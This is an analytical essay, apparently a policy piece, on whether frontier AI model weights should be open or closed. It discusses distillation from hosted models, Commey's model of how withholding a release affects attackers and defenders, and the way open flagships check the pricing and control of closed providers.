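R1 was open, but distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights. A rival can train on answers bought through an API, though the seller may forbid this and cut off accounts it suspects. A company can also use its own closed flagship to train small models, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Distillation would therefore still be possible if flagships stayed closed, but with fewer teachers available.

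Copying shortens the lag between closed flagships and small open models and makes it steadier, because developers can use each new flagship to help train the next small models. But they can't copy a flagship until it is available to customers, so copying alone won't put them ahead. If closed companies became much better at preventing copying, the lag would grow, though there seems to be no good estimate of how much.

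Dangerous skills may be harder to copy than ordinary ones if the hosted model refuses to demonstrate them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 is weak at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. However, Epoch puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, hardly longer than the six-month lag overall, so refusals don't seem to have held hacking skills back much on average.

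### Whom does the delay hold up?

Delaying a model's release could help defenders prepare, or it could leave them waiting while attackers find another model. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to compare four policies for an AI developer: keeping its model hosted, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, or publishing it with very few safeguards.

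Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, may get a substitute for a closed model by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign release. Defenders may also find a substitute, but they often have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly depend on what is freely available.

If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, it waits an average of 1/λ years for one, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability after t years, where q is how useful the AI model is to the group.

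Commey uses illustrative annual rates of finding a substitute of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, the attackers would have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders would have a 50 per cent chance. If the AI model were equally useful to both, publishing it then would add more to the defenders' capability.

The main result is that withholding a capability gives well-resourced attackers more time with it than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, defenders get more time with it, and publishing after a year would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

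This doesn't settle whether to publish, because opportunistic attackers gain almost the full capability from a release. Commey scores each policy as follows:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, such as privacy and competition, and H is the flow of harm, which rises with attackers' lead over defenders and with opportunistic misuse. The discount rate ρ gives later effects less weight, and I is a one-off loss, such as losing the ability to recall the weights.

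Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, giving defenders early access in 31.3 per cent, hosting only in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of values, the share for hosting only varied from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent.

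The assumptions matter at least as much as the formulas. Nobody has measured the two rates. Commey treats them as constant and independent, but a strong foreign release would give attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day. In the model, a substitute is also either adequate or useless. The main version assumes everyone can use published weights immediately, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3.

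A commercial halt resembles Commey's early-access policy, because defenders can use the hosted flagship before an equally capable small model becomes public. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute or the small model is released. At the illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average. Their chance is 50 per cent if the public release lags the flagship by four months, 60 per cent if it lags by six months, and 70 per cent if it lags by twelve. If defenders needed a year on average, their chance would be only 25 per cent with a four-month lag and 44 per cent with a twelve-month lag.

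The extra months could be worth having, but only if defenders use them. A commercial halt would not give defenders priority, and the companies would set its length by what sold well rather than by how long a hospital takes to fix its software.

### Power over harmless uses

Companies that closed their flagships for commercial reasons would withhold every new one, even if it was merely better at translation or accounting, whereas a safety rule would apply only to dangerous models. Waiting for those improvements would not protect the public, and people would lose a check on the companies selling them.

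By 2026, open flagships had become a check on companies selling closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If Z.ai and Moonshot had kept those models closed, they could still have competed with Anthropic through their own services, but customers couldn't have run the models themselves or paid another company to host them.

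Open weights also give users control that a hosted service doesn't. Hugging Face's staff needed that control after the July break-in, when they turned to GLM-5.2. Under a halt, they would have had to use a smaller or older model. Some safety research, including UK AISI's own, also requires access to open weights.

Defenders of closure can argue that most people need to use a good model but don't need its weights. A hosted flagship lets them use one without buying a cluster of processors, and its provider can stop misuse. Alibaba even cut the price of Qwen4-Max when it closed the model. For people who need the weights, a small model such as Qwen3.8-27B can already do much of what a flagship did six months earlier.

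This answer works well for ordinary users with ordinary tasks, but less well for a company that competes with its provider or a government that fears another country will cut off its access. Both could fall back on a small model, but they would lose the newest capabilities. Alibaba's price cut is weak evidence of what sellers would charge if every flagship were closed, because Alibaba still had to compete with Kimi K3.

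The argument about time for defence is more contested. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger case where a model adds a serious new ability to attack. That is a reason to withhold dangerous models, but not a better translation model. Özcan and colleagues would likewise base openness on demonstrated safety rather than commercial pressure. This principle counts against closing a harmless model for profit as well as opening a dangerous one for publicity.

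The companies' advantage also depends on how fast the frontier moves. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a 12-month lag leaves the public 14 points behind, nearly twice the gap Epoch measured in the first five months of 2026. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at 12 months, the gap would grow to 28 points, even though small models would also be improving faster.
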